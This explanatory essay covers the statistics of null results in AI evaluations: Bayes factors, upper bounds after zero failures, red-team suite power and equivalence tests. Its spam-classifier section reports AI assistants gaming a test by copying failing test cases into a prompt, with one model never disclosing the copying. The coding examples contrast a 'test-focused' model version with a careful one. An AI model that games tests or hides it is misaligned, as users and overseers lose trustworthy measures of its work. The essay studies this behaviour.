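where C(20,15) is the number of ways to choose which 15 tasks pass. If both versions have the pooled rate of 67.5%, the same calculation gives 0.155 × 0.140 = 0.022. The ratio is about 1.7, so the data favor a true difference of 15 points over zero by about 1.7 to 1. The bare verdict had favored zero by 1.16 to 1. The two figures do not conflict, because the verdict is a summary that leaves out the size and direction of the gap, and a reader who has the counts should use the counts.

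If the results were swapped, so that the careful version passed 12 tasks and the test-focused version 15, the p-value and the power would be the same as before, but the data would favor zero over "the careful version passes 15 points more" by 4.8 to 1. A null result from a larger experiment can instead favor a difference. In another invented example, with 150 tasks per arm and 80% power, the careful version passes 108 and the test-focused version 93. The p-value is 0.07, a null result, but the counts favor rates of 75% and 60% over equal rates by 3.4 to 1. *Four reasons to prefer Bayesian analyses over significance testing* (Dienes and Mclatchie, 2017) uses cases based on real research to show that a null result from a high-powered study can be no evidence for zero, and that one from a low-powered study can be substantial evidence for it.

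The figure of 1.7 to 1 is generous to the effect because it assumes a difference of 15 points, exactly what the experiment observed. No other pair of rates fits the counts better. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) uses the best-fitting value to set a bound, because when a hypothesis allows many values, no way of weighting them can predict the data better than that single value does. In the paper's example, the data favor one hypothesis over its rival by 20.67 to 1 when all the rival's values get equal weight, but by only 2.73 to 1 when a critic picks the rival's best value. For the invented dataset, no alternative can do better than about 1.7 to 1 against equal rates of 67.5%.

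Few people who think that dispositions matter would predict a difference of exactly 15 points. A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio that lets each hypothesis cover a range of values. The probability of the data under each hypothesis is then an average over its range, weighted by the prior, which is how plausible each value was before the data came in.

A common choice treats every pass rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible for each version, independently of the other. Every count from 0 to 20 is then equally likely in each arm, so the probability of getting 15 and 12 is 1/21 × 1/21 = 1/441, or 0.0023. Under the null hypothesis, the versions share one unknown rate, with every value equally plausible. Every total from 0 to 40 passes then has probability 1/41. Given a total of 27, the chance that it splits into 15 and 12 is 0.162, by the same counting that Fisher's exact test uses, so the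 probability of getting 15 and 12 is 1/41 × 0.162, or 0.0040. The ratio of the two probabilities is again about 1.7, but this time it favors zero difference.

The same 40 attempts therefore favor a difference by 1.7 to 1 or no difference by 1.7 to 1, depending on which alternative is compared with zero. The first alternative used only the rates that turned out to fit the results best. The second allowed almost any outcome, so it gave little probability to any particular one. It put 36% of its weight on gaps of more than 40 points in one direction or the other, and most such gaps make a result of 15 and 12 very unlikely.

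### Are the priors arbitrary?

Critics of Bayes factors see this dependence on the prior as a serious defect. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox*, proves that for a standard test of a mean, any result significant at the 0.05 level can favor either hypothesis, depending on how widely the prior is spread over possible effects. In one example with 50 observations and a p-value of 0.046, the Bayes factor favors an effect by 1.2 to 1 when the prior has a standard deviation of 0.8, but favors no effect by about 1.5 to 1 when the standard deviation is 1.5. Lovric considers both priors reasonable. He argues that two analysts who test the same data will at least compute the same p-value, while their Bayes factors may favor different hypotheses.

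That example is less alarming than it sounds, since both analysts should conclude they have learned very little. Lovric's larger example is harder to dismiss, because with 5,000 observations and a p-value of 0.05, the evidence ranges from 1.6 to 1 for an effect to nearly 21 to 1 against it.

For pass rates, the form of the prior can matter as much as its width. *A Puzzle of Proportions* (Dablander, Huth and colleagues, 2021) compares independent uniform priors with a prior on the log odds ratio, which links the two rates so that learning one changes what to expect of the other. In a trial of blood-pressure control in pregnancy, 15 of 493 women in one arm and 13 of 488 in the other lost the pregnancy. The data favored no difference by 12 to 1 under the uniform priors, but by only 1.2 to 1 under the linked prior. In a large aspirin trial, 26 of about 11,000 people on placebo and 10 of about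 11,000 on aspirin had fatal heart attacks. Those data favored no effect by 20 to 1 under the uniform priors, but favored an effect by 5 to 1 under the linked prior.

The gap is widest when both rates are close to 0 or 100%, as in an easy evaluation. If both arms pass all of 100 tasks, the uniform priors give 51 to 1 in favor of no difference, while the linked prior gives 1.4 to 1. Dablander and colleagues recommend the linked prior, and their argument is even stronger for two versions of one AI model than for two medical treatments. Anyone who learns that the careful version passes 98% of tasks will expect the test-focused version to pass most of them too, an inference that independent uniform priors rule out.

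Uniform priors do much less harm when they are used to compute an interval. The code accompanying *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* gives each model's pass rate a uniform prior and uses it to compute an interval for the difference between the models. When Dablander and colleagues computed such intervals for their medical trials, the two kinds of prior led to very similar conclusions.

Defenders of Bayes factors answer that they are meant to depend on the prior. Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios*, argue that a prior is part of the hypothesis, so a researcher who changes the prior is asking a different question and should expect a different answer. The researcher can state the prior and report the Bayes factor over a range of reasonable choices, a practice called sensitivity analysis. Sometimes the resulting Bayes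 factors fall within a narrow range. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, describe a made-up trial of a reading app with 200 pupils and a p-value of 0.034. Priors with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 give Bayes factors of 2.6, 2.2 and 1.3 for an effect, so the evidence is weak under all three.

The next table does the same for the invented coding data.

| Alternative to "no difference" (invented data) | What the data favor |
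|---|---|
| Pass rates of exactly 75% and 60% | A difference, 1.7 to 1 |
| Careful version ahead, all such pairs of rates equally plausible | Neither, about 1 to 1 |
| Linked rates, with small odds ratios more plausible than large ones | No difference, 1.25 to 1 |
| Independent uniform rates | No difference, 1.7 to 1 |
| Pass rates of exactly 75% and 35% | No difference, 8 to 1 |

*The first and last rows compare the alternative with equal rates of 67.5%. The third uses the default prior that Dablander and colleagues describe.*

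*Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* (Dienes, 2014) follows a convention that treats a Bayes factor between 1/3 and 3 as too weak to support either hypothesis. The first four rows all fall inside that range. Which of those alternatives best expresses "the disposition matters" is debatable, but 40 attempts provide little evidence to distinguish any of them from zero. The data do count against the alternative in the last row, a 40-point gap, which is the smallest the design could detect with 80% power.

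The objection about priors is therefore a good reason to distrust a single Bayes factor from a default setting, but not to go back to the bare verdict. A power calculation also needs an assumed effect. Dienes argues that this effect, the smallest difference worth caring about, is often the hardest to specify, whereas a Bayes factor can work from a rough expected size or a maximum. However, as Patra and Jha point out, even a large Bayes factor favouring a difference of exactly zero over some alternative does not show that the difference is too small to matter, which needs a separate test.

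Hoekstra, Monden and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine*, reanalyzed 43 null results from a year of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. On average the data strongly supported no effect, but the strength of that support varied, and sample size predicted it better than the p-value, which was not a reliable predictor. These results assume uniform priors. When Dablander and colleagues reanalyzed 39 of the comparisons, the median Bayes factor for no effect fell from 12.3 with uniform priors to 4.8 with a prior that links the two groups' rates.

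Results from trials of addiction treatments were much less conclusive. *Using Bayes factors for testing hypotheses about intervention effectiveness in addictions research* examines 55 non-significant results from 12 studies. Only 20% had a Bayes factor below 1/3, which supports no effect, and 4% had one above 3, which supports an effect. The other 76% were inconclusive, and more than half of those leaned toward an effect. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) applies Bayes factors to replication studies, which a later section covers.

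### How hard anyone looked

A failure to detect something should change belief only if somebody searched for it. Stephens gives the example of a person in a cabin who wonders whether a bear has passed by. Finding no tracks in the snow is evidence against a bear if the person went outside and looked. Someone who stayed indoors would see no tracks whether or not a bear had come, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and belief should not change.

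A null result from a very small evaluation should barely change a reader's belief. With five tasks per arm and true pass rates of 75% and 60%, Fisher's exact test would give a significant result 2.6% of the time. With equal rates of 67.5%, it would do so 1.4% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a null result is therefore 0.986/0.974, or about 1.01, which raises the probability of no effect from 50% to 50.3%. An experimenter could still truthfully report "no evidence that the disposition affects code" after such a test.

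Selective reporting has a similar effect even when each experiment is sound. Suppose a developer who wants to announce "no difference" runs five separate experiments, each with 80% power to detect a 15-point difference, and publishes one with a non-significant result. If the difference is real, the chance of getting at least one null result to publish is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If there is no difference, the chance is practically 100%. A reader who knows how the developer chose the result should use a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 instead of 4.75. With 18% power, the ratio is almost exactly 1. In Stephens's version, a friend always covers up bear tracks, so clean snow gives a person in the cabin who knows about the friend no evidence about whether a bear has been there.

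In *There's no evidence that …* (Statisticians React to the News, 2021), Simon Raper suggests asking politicians who use the phrase what studies have looked for the evidence and whether there is any evidence that the opposite is true. The second question is useful because it exposes data too weak to support either claim. Someone who has flipped a coin ten times may have no evidence that it is biased, but they have no good evidence that it is fair either.

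Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that this probabilistic account does not fit how some scientists work. Paleogeologists appeal to missing evidence even when they had little hope of finding any. Brewer defends this practice as pragmatic because it gives researchers a framework for investigating related hypotheses. In the coding case, a small null result might prompt an experimenter to check whether the tasks offered any shortcuts for a test-focused model. That is a good reason to run the next experiment, but it does not make the null result stronger evidence than its likelihood ratio allows.

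The problem is worse for rare behavior. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines how much red-teamers, testers who try to provoke harmful output, learn about whether a model can produce it at all. If they find an example and reproduce it with a procedure that gives a false alarm 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 100 to 1 in favor of the model being able to produce harmful output. If they find nothing, the ratio stays close to 1, because a model that can produce harmful output but rarely does will usually produce none during testing either.

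## What can be concluded when no failures are seen

Finding no harmful output is weak evidence that a model cannot produce any, but it does put an upper limit on how often the model plausibly does so. The same calculation gives this limit for any unwanted behavior that a model shows in none of *n* trials.

### The upper bound and the rule of three

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. It behaves well on one trial with probability 1 − *p*, so its chance of a clean record over *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over 20 trials, a model that misbehaves 5% of the time has a 36% chance of a clean record, and one that misbehaves 10% of the time has a 12% chance. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

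(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 20 trials the bound is 13.9%, so zero failures in 20 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one in seven.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983.

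| Trials, all without failure | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

These bounds are one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is on the high side. A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% on that side, which raises the upper limit for zero failures in 20 trials to 16.8%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* describes exact intervals as too wide in general, but the Wilson upper limit for this result is nearly the same, at 16.1%.

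Surgeons needed the rule because many of them were reporting operations with no serious complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No patient in these series lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. A smaller series has a higher bound because it contains less information, not because the operation is more dangerous.

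When no failures are seen, the upper bound on the failure rate is a poor estimate of the true rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent, but this does not mean the new agent is twelve times as dangerous. If the prior has a mean equal to the old agent's risk and a 95% chance that the new risk is less than five times as high, the data lower the expected risk to 0.022%. The result depends heavily on the prior. With zero events in 20 trials, priors that statisticians commonly call uninformative give 95% limits ranging from almost zero to 13.3%.

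Using the upper bound as a cautious estimate can also lead to understating a danger. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. She would certainly have had the disorder if the test's false-positive rate were zero, but her chance of having it would have been under 2% if the rate were at the upper bound. Winkler and colleagues used their best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, and got about 5%.

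### Two zeros in an experiment on AI assistants

In 2026, a developer asked an AI assistant to improve a spam classifier by adding new examples to its prompt. The assistant copied the failing test cases into the prompt, which raised the test score without showing that the classifier would do better on other messages. To find out how common this was, the developer gave four models the classifier's prompt and its 20 test messages and asked for about ten more diverse examples, repeating the same request 20 times with each model.

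| Model | Runs that copied test cases | Exact 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 | 0% to 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 20 | 0% to 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 20 | 32% to 77% |
| Qwen3-coder | 15 of 20 | 51% to 91% |

The zeros are good evidence that GPT-5 and Sonnet 5 copy less often than the other two models when given this request. Even for 0 of 20 against 11 of 20, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.00015. But the zeros do not show that either model never copies, or that the two copy equally often. Newcombe's interval for the difference between their copying rates runs from −16 to +16 percentage points, so one could copy in a tenth of runs and the other in almost none.

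The bound also applies only to the behavior that the experimenter counted, which here was verbatim or nearly verbatim copying. Sonnet 5 wrote examples that mimicked the templates of the test cases, so a definition that included mimicry could have given it a count above zero. Questions about a subset of runs have smaller samples and therefore looser bounds. Qwen3-coder copied in 15 runs and disclosed it in none of them, which gives an upper bound of 18% on how often it discloses copying.

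### Bounding one model's rate and comparing two models

The experiment could separate a rate near zero from a rate above 50% with only 20 runs per model. Most safety comparisons involve much smaller differences. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, published in July 2026, calculates what eight existing test suites could show if a model gave harmful output on 1% of prompts and its successor on 0.5%. With a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, which replaces 1.96 with 1.645, the usual power formula gives

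*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995)/0.005² ≈ 3,679 prompts per arm

for 80% power. A two-sided test needs 4,670. The paper also simulated 8,000 comparisons for each suite. Power ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%, so even the largest suite would often miss a halving of the harm rate.

| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% | Upper bound after zero failures |
|---|---|---|---|
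| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 1.19% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 0.14% |

*Four of the eight suites. The bounds are one-sided and treat the prompts as independent.*

Bounding one model's failure rate is much easier than comparing two models' rates. A model that fails on 1% of prompts has only a 0.5% chance of showing no failures on AdvBench, so seeing none is strong evidence that the rate is below 1%. But AdvBench would detect a difference between rates of 1% and 0.5% less than a quarter of the time. It would produce about five failures from one model and two or three from the other, and counts that small overlap too often to show which model is safer.

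The simulation treats the two arms as independent, although evaluators can give both models the same prompts. In the best case, every prompt that makes the safer model fail also makes the other one fail. Their results would then differ on only 0.5% of prompts, and the same formula would require about 1,230 shared prompts. Pairing reduces the number of prompts needed, but three of the four suites in the table would still be too small.

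The power figures also depend on the 1% rate, which the paper assumes for every suite. At 8%, half of the suites have adequate power. The suites also don't all measure the same thing. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The figures are best read as showing what a test of each size could detect.

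A clean record is weak evidence about rarer harms. If the true rate is 0.1%, a model will have a clean record on AdvBench 59% of the time. By the likelihood ratio from the previous section, a clean record on AdvBench favors a rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, but favors 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1.

A single failure can be evidence for the lower of two failure rates. A model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times on AdvBench on average, so observing just one failure favors a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate by about 7 to 1. But if the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure favors the higher rate by 1.5 to 1.

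The evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds that a model is safe and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The paper's decision rule then requires a likelihood ratio of 100 to 1. A test with no failures needs 915 prompts to favor a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% that strongly. Favoring half the rate over the full rate takes 9,204 prompts if the full rate is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. If the full rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would not double the odds that the model has the lower rate. The paper concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence about harms that rare.

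One alternative is a red-team campaign in which a skilled tester adapts each prompt to the model's previous answers. Because the prompts depend on each other, the whole campaign is one trial, even if it includes 100 prompts. It can still be very informative. For example, if campaigns find harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, finding nothing is 9 times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. If they find harm in 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing is only 1.5 times as likely. The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign therefore depends on how often such campaigns find harm in acceptable models, as well as in unsafe ones.

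### Which trials count toward *n*

The bound assumes that the trials are independent and come from the situations the experimenter cares about. The situations need not be equally risky. If the experimenter picks each prompt at random from those that users send and runs it once, the bound applies to the average failure rate across all such prompts. Prompts built from shared templates provide less information than the same number of independent prompts, like the grouped tasks discussed earlier.

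The right unit to count may be much larger than a single run. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) tested how often a method for finding faults in a simulated decision system reported a fault in a healthy component. They ran about 3.5 million simulated episodes, but episodes from the same component are not independent evidence about other components. They therefore counted 20 components, found no false reports and gave an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-report rate, within the 20% tolerance they had fixed in advance. They also excluded combinations of component and demand level with too little data for a fault to show. A trial that could not have revealed a failure should not count toward *n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly tells medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm before they interpret a zero.

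Finding no failures on one set of prompts puts no upper bound on the failure rate for a different set, unless the experimenter can justify assuming that failures are about as common in both. Test prompts often differ from what users write. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user messages. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the users' messages. Those messages came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

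The most serious violation is to run one prompt many times. All 80 runs of the spam-classifier experiment used the same request about the same classifier, so the 14% bound applies only to how often GPT-5 copies test cases in response to that request. The experiment sampled only one request of this kind, and with *n* = 1 the formula gives an upper bound of 95% on the share of such requests on which GPT-5 would copy.

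Small changes in a prompt's wording can have large effects. *Read and Ignore* (2026) studied self-directed AI agents in public-service scenarios, with ten runs for each wording of the prompt. In an education scenario, 60% of Qwen2.5-7B's runs under the original prompt included a statement that it needed an instruction, compared with none under one rewording and all under another. An experimenter who tested only the wording that produced no such statements would calculate an upper bound of 26% on their rate, although another wording produced them in every run. Each model's general type of outcome, however, stayed the same under every rewording.

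*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared repeating requests with rewording them. For two models, the experimenters sent each of 370 requests five times in its original form. The answers usually differed in wording, at least for DeepSeek-V3, but no request that had received a safe answer ever received an unsafe one. Across five forms of each request, 1.3 to 2.2 times as many requests received at least one unsafe answer as with the original form alone. Different requests failed under different forms, so the average for each form understated the share of requests that could fail. The repeats used a temperature of zero, so repetition at ordinary settings might have found more failures.

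Even a good sample of prompts may be too small for a widely used product. Zero failures in 3,000 trials is still consistent with a failure rate of 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, got more information from such tests by estimating the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful answer, even when the model had not given one in testing. They took the ten prompts with the highest probabilities, fitted a line to how quickly such prompts become rarer as the risk rises, and extended the line to larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same source, so it cannot correct for a test that used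 only one wording.

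## How to show that a difference is too small to matter

An upper bound on a failure rate is useful only to someone who knows what rate would be acceptable. Similarly, a comparison between two arms can show that the true difference is too small to matter only if the experimenter says how large a difference would matter. No experiment can show that the difference is exactly zero, because a difference of a hundredth of a point would produce practically the same data.

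### Accepting the null hypothesis when power was high

Many researchers have followed an older rule that says to accept the null hypothesis if a test had high power and its result was not significant. Statisticians have disagreed about the word "accept" since the 1930s. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who introduced the two types of error, called a test "a rule of behavior" that keeps mistakes rare in the long run. To accept a hypothesis in this sense is to act, for now, as if it were true. Error Statistics' *Neyman distinguishing tests of statistical hypotheses and tests of significance* (2015) quotes a study of home ownership in which Neyman explained a conclusion in the same way, as having "decided to act on the assumption" that people with high scores were more likely to succeed. Their rival R. A. Fisher saw tests as a way to learn from data. Lehmann's *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories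 of Testing Hypotheses* (1993) recounts that Fisher insisted that facts which fail to contradict a hypothesis do not prove it.

Both views help explain what a team might do after a null result in the coding experiment. If the test-focused version is cheaper and a mistake would be easy to reverse, the team can reasonably deploy it and act as if the disposition were harmless, but it should not tell other teams that it has shown this.

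*Karl Pearson and R. A. Fisher on Statistical Tests* (Inman, 1994) reprints letters to *Nature* from 1935 in which the fisheries naturalist H. J. Buchanan-Wollaston complained about this confusion. He objected that British researchers used one test to show both that a hypothesis was false and that its opposite was true, although between the two lay a large region in which "Judgment must be reserved." Karl Pearson, Egon's father, replied that he had never used his test to assert that a hypothesis was true. He had never found a bell curve to fit anything "if there are enough observations", and with fewer than about 100 he could hardly tell a bell curve from a rectangle. Similarly, two versions of an AI model almost certainly differ by some tiny amount, which a small experiment will miss and a large enough one will find.

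Neyman came to use power as a guide to evidence. In a 1955 paper quoted on the blog Error Statistics, he warned against treating a failure to reject the null hypothesis as confirmation of it when the chance of detecting a real discrepancy was "extremely slim". He added that the situation would be "radically different" if the power were above 0.95. The best-known version of this idea came later, from the psychologist Jacob Cohen. If a design has 80% power to detect a certain difference and the result is not significant, Cohen's rule allows the researcher to conclude that the true difference is smaller than that, with a 20% risk of error.

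### The case against the power rule

By 2001, articles in 19 journals had recommended power calculations for interpreting null results. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, argued that all of these calculations rest on a mistake.

The simplest version treats the observed difference as the true one and calculates the power to detect it, which some statistical software does automatically. For the invented experiment, this "observed power" is 18%. It adds no information, because the p-value already determines it. In a two-sided z-test, a p-value of 0.30 gives an observed power of about 18%, whether the experiment had 20 tasks or 20,000. A p-value of 0.05 gives about 50%, so a null result from this test never has high observed power.

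Cohen's rule avoids this problem by calculating power for a difference chosen in advance, but it can lead a researcher to accept the null hypothesis in the experiment with stronger evidence against it. Suppose that two experiments both find pass rates of 73% and 67%, one with 100 tasks per arm and the other with 400. The smaller experiment has a p-value of 0.35 and 34% power to detect a 10-point difference, while the larger has a p-value of 0.06 and 87% power. A researcher who requires 80% power would accept the null hypothesis only in the larger experiment, even though its result is more standard errors from zero. Hoenig and Heisey call this the "power approach paradox".

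The paradox is a strong objection to claiming that the difference is zero, but a weaker one to claiming that it is under 10 points, because the larger experiment excludes more of the large differences. Its 95% interval runs from about 0 to +12 points, while the smaller experiment's runs from −7 to +19. But +12 is still more than 10, so the researcher would have accepted a claim that the data do not support.

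The rule also gets harder to satisfy as measurement improves. With 4,200 tasks per arm, the standard error is about 1 point. If the pass rates are 71% and 69%, the difference is significant, so under the rule we can't call it negligible, even though the estimate is precise and far below 10 points. Hoenig and Heisey cite an earlier description of the rule as essentially "upside down" for this reason.

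Some later writers think that this criticism has spread too far. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) points out that the case against observed power does not apply to every power calculation made after the data are collected. *“The Abuse of Power” by J. M. Hoenig and D. M. Heisey* (2024), a blog post about their paper, defends the detectable effect size as a decent rough guide to how uncertain a null result is. The post says the real argument against it is that a confidence interval does the same job better. An example in Hoenig and Heisey's paper suggests that the rough guide can give a similar result to the confidence interval, since the difference detectable with 95% power is 3.29 and the upper 95% confidence bound is 3.04.

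Ordinary power calculations treat every null result as if it had only just missed significance. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has proposed using the actual result instead. She calculates the probability of a result further from zero than the observed one, if the true difference were as large as some stated amount. If that probability is high, the data are good evidence that the true difference is smaller than that amount. Mayo explains on Error Statistics that this "severity" can be high even when power is low.

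In the invented data, the careful version's pass rate was 15 points higher, with a standard error of 14.6. If its true advantage were 40 points, an observed gap above 15 would occur about 96% of the time, so the data are good evidence that the advantage is below 40. If its true advantage were 10 points, a gap above 15 would occur only 37% of the time, so the data are poor evidence that the advantage is below 10. Each of these probabilities equals one minus the p-value from a one-sided test of the hypothesis that the advantage is at least that large, so the repaired power rule is one of the two one-sided tests that make up an equivalence test.

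### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by starting from the hypothesis that the difference is large enough to matter, which the experimenter has to reject. Before seeing the data, the experimenter has to set the equivalence margin, which is the largest difference that would still be too small to matter.

Let *D* be the careful version's true pass rate minus the test-focused version's, and suppose the margin is 10 points. A difference can be too large in either direction, so there are two hypotheses to reject:

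*D* ≤ −10 points, and *D* ≥ +10 points.

The experimenter tests each null hypothesis with a one-sided test at the 0.05 level and concludes that the versions are equivalent only after rejecting both. This procedure is called two one-sided tests, or TOST.

In the invented experiment, the observed difference of 15 points is 25 points above −10. Dividing 25 by the standard error of 14.6 gives *z* = 1.71, which is above the one-sided threshold of 1.645, so the experimenter can reject the hypothesis that the test-focused version is at least 10 points better. To reject the hypothesis that the careful version is at least 10 points better, the observed difference would have to be well below +10. It is 5 points above +10, which gives a p-value of 0.63. The equivalence test therefore fails, as it should when the observed difference is larger than the margin.

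Both tests reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin, so checking the interval can replace running the tests. Here the interval runs from −9 to +39 points, or from −9 to +37 by Newcombe's method. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test is one-sided at the 5% level. The total risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%, since the true difference cannot be too large in both directions at once.

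An experiment with 20 tasks per arm could not have passed this test. Even if each version had passed 14 of its 20 tasks, the 90% interval for the difference would have run from −24 to +24 points. At that 70% pass rate, the interval for a tie fits within a 10-point margin only with at least about 114 tasks per arm.

### Significant or not, equivalent or not

A test for a difference and a test for equivalence can each be significant or not, so there are four possible combinations of results. The next table gives an example of each.

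| Passes in each arm (invented data) | 95% interval | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 12 of 20 | −14 to +44 | −9 to +39 | No | No |
| 355 and 345 of 500 | −4 to +8 | −3 to +7 | No | Yes |
| 1,440 and 1,360 of 2,000 | +1 to +7 | +2 to +6 | Yes | Yes |
| 150 and 120 of 200 | +6 to +24 | +7 to +23 | Yes | No |

*Intervals are in percentage points and use the simple normal formula.*

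Small evaluations usually belong in the row with 20 tasks per arm, where the data settle neither question, although people who say "we found no difference" usually want readers to think of the row with 500. The intervals in the row with 200 exclude zero but still extend below 10 points, so the experiment has shown a difference without showing that it is large enough to matter.

A difference can also be real but negligible. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether each of 12 models' scores in the two languages differed by less than 10 points. All 12 passed this equivalence test. Four also had a statistically significant gap, but none of those gaps was larger than 4.8 points.

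A 90% interval can cause confusion when one end is close to zero. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared listeners' ratings of a small model and GPT-4o mini on a five-point scale. The 90% interval for the difference was +0.002 to +0.229, which excludes zero but lies inside the margin of 0.25. A 95% interval would run from about −0.02 to +0.25, so the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level.

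### How many tasks an equivalence test needs

Suppose the true difference is zero and both versions pass 70% of tasks. An experimenter who wants an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence can work backward from the 90% interval. The interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side of the observed difference, so it fits between −*m* and *m* only if the size of the observed difference is less than *m* minus 1.645 standard errors.

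For that to happen 80% of the time, 10% of possible results can fall too far on each side. On a bell curve, 10% of results lie more than 1.28 standard errors above the center, and another 10% lie more than 1.28 below it. The margin must therefore be 1.645 + 1.28, or about 2.93, standard errors wide on each side. The variance of the difference is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3/*n* = 0.42/*n*, which gives

*n* = 2.93² × 0.42/*m*² = 3.6/*m*² tasks per arm.

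With a margin of 10 points (*m* = 0.10), this is about 360. With a margin of 5 points, it is about 1,440.

| Claim to support with 80% power | Margin of 10 points | Margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent, if the true difference is zero | 360 | 1,440 |
| Equivalent, if the true difference is half the margin | 1,040 | 4,150 |
| Test-focused version not worse by the margin or more, if the true difference is zero | 260 | 1,040 |

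*Tasks per arm, with one attempt per task and pass rates close to 70%.*

Detecting a 10-point difference at similar pass rates takes about 330 tasks per arm, and ruling one out takes only slightly more. It takes many more when the margin is small or the true difference is not quite zero. With 360 tasks per arm, the chance of demonstrating equivalence within 10 points is 80% if the true difference is zero, but just over 40% if it is 5 points.

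Running both versions on the same tasks also reduces the number of attempts needed. If the true difference is zero, the variance of the paired difference on one task is the share of tasks on which the versions disagree. With 25% disagreement, a margin of 10 points requires about 215 shared tasks, or 430 attempts in total instead of 720. The same margin requires about 86 shared tasks if the versions disagree on only 10% of them.

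### Choosing the margin

The experimenter can make an equivalence test easy to pass by choosing a wide margin, so a reader should look at the margin first. It should depend on the decision that the result will inform. A team that would switch models to gain 5 points cannot call a 10-point difference negligible. The margin should also depend on the baseline score, because a 10-point drop from 70% raises the number of failures by a third, while the same drop from 98% multiplies it by six.

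In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration issued final guidance in 2016 that covers how to choose the margin in trials meant to show that a drug is not worse than an existing one, according to Rho, a company that helps to run clinical trials. AI researchers mostly choose their own margins, and their reasons vary widely. *NOLLI* used a margin of 10 points, the width of the tolerance it had allowed when setting the difficulty of its puzzles. The audio paper compared its margin of 0.25 points with a rule of thumb, half the standard deviation of the ratings, which would have given 0.44. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' responses deviated from what fidelity required. It used a margin of 5 points for 28 pairwise comparisons among eight models with large deviations, because 30 to 48 points separated those eight from the high-fidelity models.

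These choices are stated openly, so readers can dispute them, but none is based on how much a difference would matter to a user. A gap of 5 points is small compared with one of 48, but it may still decide which model is worth buying. Half a standard deviation is an especially poor guide for pass rates. At a 70% pass rate, the standard deviation of a single result is 46 points, so the rule would allow a margin of 23 points.

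*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) is a cautionary example similar to the coding question. It tested whether manipulating a model's preferences changed its performance, and reported results consistent with equivalence within 5 points. But 5 points was also the smallest effect that would have counted as evidence that preferences affect performance, and the paper acknowledges that its result is compatible with an effect of that size. The test used only three averages, one per run, and the runs differed only through randomness on the server, so the error estimate left out variation from the choice of problems.

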